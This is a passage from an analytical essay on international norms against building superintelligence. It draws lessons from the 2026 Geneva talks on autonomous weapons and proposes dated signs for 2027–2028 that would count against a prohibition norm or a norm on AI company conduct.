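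In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs, met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a binding agreement. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the meeting. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to these words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

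Delegates gave themselves two more years to work on an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Both descriptions are reasonable, so it helps to have a deadline set beforehand. The conference missed the one Guterres had set, whether it was to start negotiations in 2026, as the newspaper reports, or to conclude a binding agreement by the end of that year, as Anews reports.

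The Geneva text also shows how a consensus rule can mislead an observer. Its final wording reflects what the most reluctant government would accept, while the earlier proposals show what most governments wanted, so someone looking for a norm should read both. If the UN ever discusses a ban on superintelligence under the same rule, a weak final document would be poor evidence of how many governments supported the ban.

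The slow progress of the campaign against autonomous weapons is also a reason not to expect a treaty on superintelligence soon. Campaigners needed five years to win over Human Rights Watch, and after nineteen years they still have no treaty. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is little more than a year old, so the lack of a treaty by 2028 would be weak evidence against a prohibition norm. But if two-thirds of the world's governments still can't get binding rules on autonomous weapons by then, that would be a reason for less optimism about a superintelligence ban, which starts with almost no government support.

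### Signs to look for in 2027 and 2028

An observer could fix the following signs now. Each would count against one of the two norms if it occurred by the date given.

| By | What would happen | Counts against | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Anthropic starts the pretraining it postponed without explaining what has improved, and no outside evaluator, official or rival asks | Conduct norm | Straw in the wind |
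| September 2027 | Guterres's successor and the leaders who asked for controls on AI in 2026 do not raise the subject at the General Assembly | Conduct norm | Straw in the wind |
| December 2027 | A company or state announces its first bid without giving reasons, and nobody with influence outside the campaign objects to the goal | Prohibition norm | Hoop |
| December 2027 | The British bill has lapsed, and no governing party or main opposition party in any country has promised a similar one | Prohibition norm | Straw in the wind |
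| December 2027 | Several companies resume work that they paused for safety without meeting any stated condition, and no other developer or government complains | Conduct norm | Hoop |
| November 2028 | Neither main candidate for US president supports a ban | Prohibition norm | Straw in the wind |
| December 2028 | A breach as serious as the attack on Hugging Face draws no reaction from anyone except the victim | Conduct norm | Hoop |
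| December 2028 | Sponsors have reintroduced the American ban, but no committee has voted on it | Prohibition norm | Straw in the wind |
| December 2028 | No major human rights organisation, supplier or investment fund has opposed a company because of its goal | Prohibition norm | Straw in the wind |

The current American bills will lapse automatically in January, so their lapse is not on the list. The next Congress will be a better test, because if committees led by Democrats never vote on a ban, its supporters will find it harder to blame their opponents.

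A hoop test only counts if the occasion for it arises. If no company or state announces its first bid by December 2027, the test for the prohibition norm is void, neither passed nor failed. The same applies to the conduct norm if there is no serious breach. The observer should also decide now what counts as an objection. One possible rule is that it must come from a government, a national academy of sciences, a large investor or a major supplier, and must criticise the goal, not only the company's safety record.

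An emerging norm can fail even a hoop test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if a prohibition norm were emerging, there would be a 20 per cent chance that nobody influential objected to a new bid, perhaps because the newcomer was too obscure to notice. Without a norm, the chance would be 90 per cent. With a prior of 10 per cent, silence after one new bid would lower the probability of the norm to about 2.4 per cent. That is low enough for most purposes, but the observer should be willing to reconsider if a government then condemned another bid.

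The weaker signs add up if they are independent. A cautious rule would be to abandon the claim that a prohibition norm is emerging if, by the end of 2028, nobody influential has objected to a new bid to build superintelligence and at least three of the four weaker signs against the norm have appeared. An observer could use a different rule but should choose it before seeing the results.

### Not yet emerging, or tried and rejected

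Some of these signs would show only that the norm is not yet emerging. It may still emerge later, because people in power haven't had to consider it. Other signs would show that they have rejected the norm, perhaps after considering it carefully or even adopting it for a time.

Alcohol prohibition is a good example of rejection. The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol from 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, and Finland ended its own ban after a referendum. Both countries had seen smuggling and illegal drinking under their bans. People today don't expect a brewery to justify its existence, but they do expect it not to sell to children, and most condemn drunk driving. So a conduct norm can survive, or grow stronger, after a prohibition fails.

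Orchard and Wiener note that opponents can leave a proposed change stymied, stalled or blocked. The campaign against autonomous weapons counts as stalled because most governments keep asking for a treaty while opponents weaken the text at each meeting. It would be a clearer sign of rejection if supporters stopped asking, or if governments that had backed a treaty publicly changed their minds.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction between disputes over a norm's application and disputes over its validity is also relevant here. In 2008, after a cyclone hit Myanmar, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested invoking the Responsibility to Protect to deliver aid without the government's consent. Other governments widely rejected the idea, and the UN's adviser on the doctrine called it a misapplication. The dispute was only about how the doctrine applied. Similarly, if governments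 banned superintelligence and then declined to act against one model because it was not capable enough to be covered, their decision would not count against the ban.

If a bill to ban superintelligence lapses without a debate, a norm may still emerge later. The same is true if one government refuses to support a ban, even the government of a critical state. Recorded votes against a ban in several parliaments, each after a full debate, would be stronger evidence of rejection, especially if former supporters changed sides. The strongest evidence would be a government adopting a ban and then repealing it without being criticized.

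### What would refute the sceptics

The claim that no norm exists must also be refutable. If a sceptic explains every pause as marketing, every excuse as lobbying and every law as politics, no evidence could count against the claim. A constructivist who finds norms everywhere makes the same mistake.

A lack of unanimity would not show that no norm is emerging. Simmons and Jo concluded that the core norms of international criminal law were robust, although people still disagreed about how to apply them. A norm against building superintelligence could also exist while the United States or China argued over its terms.

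A sceptic about the conduct norm should change her mind if a company that had suffered no incident accepted a long delay that its investors opposed, and rivals that carried on had to defend themselves to governments with no commercial stake. One company's delay could be an eccentric choice, but if its rivals felt they had to explain themselves, that would show they thought the standard applied to them too.

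She would need different evidence to believe that a prohibition norm was emerging, such as a cloud provider refusing a profitable contract because the customer wanted to build superintelligence, or a government abandoning its own secret programme because it feared condemnation. The evidence would be stronger if the people who made these decisions disliked the norm, as Eisenhower disliked the rule against atomic weapons.

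The lawsuit by the state attorneys general could be a difficult test of the sceptic's view. If it brings thousands of internal messages into court by the end of 2028, and the managers deciding whether to pause discuss only costs, lawyers and publicity in them, she will have much better evidence for her view than anyone has now.
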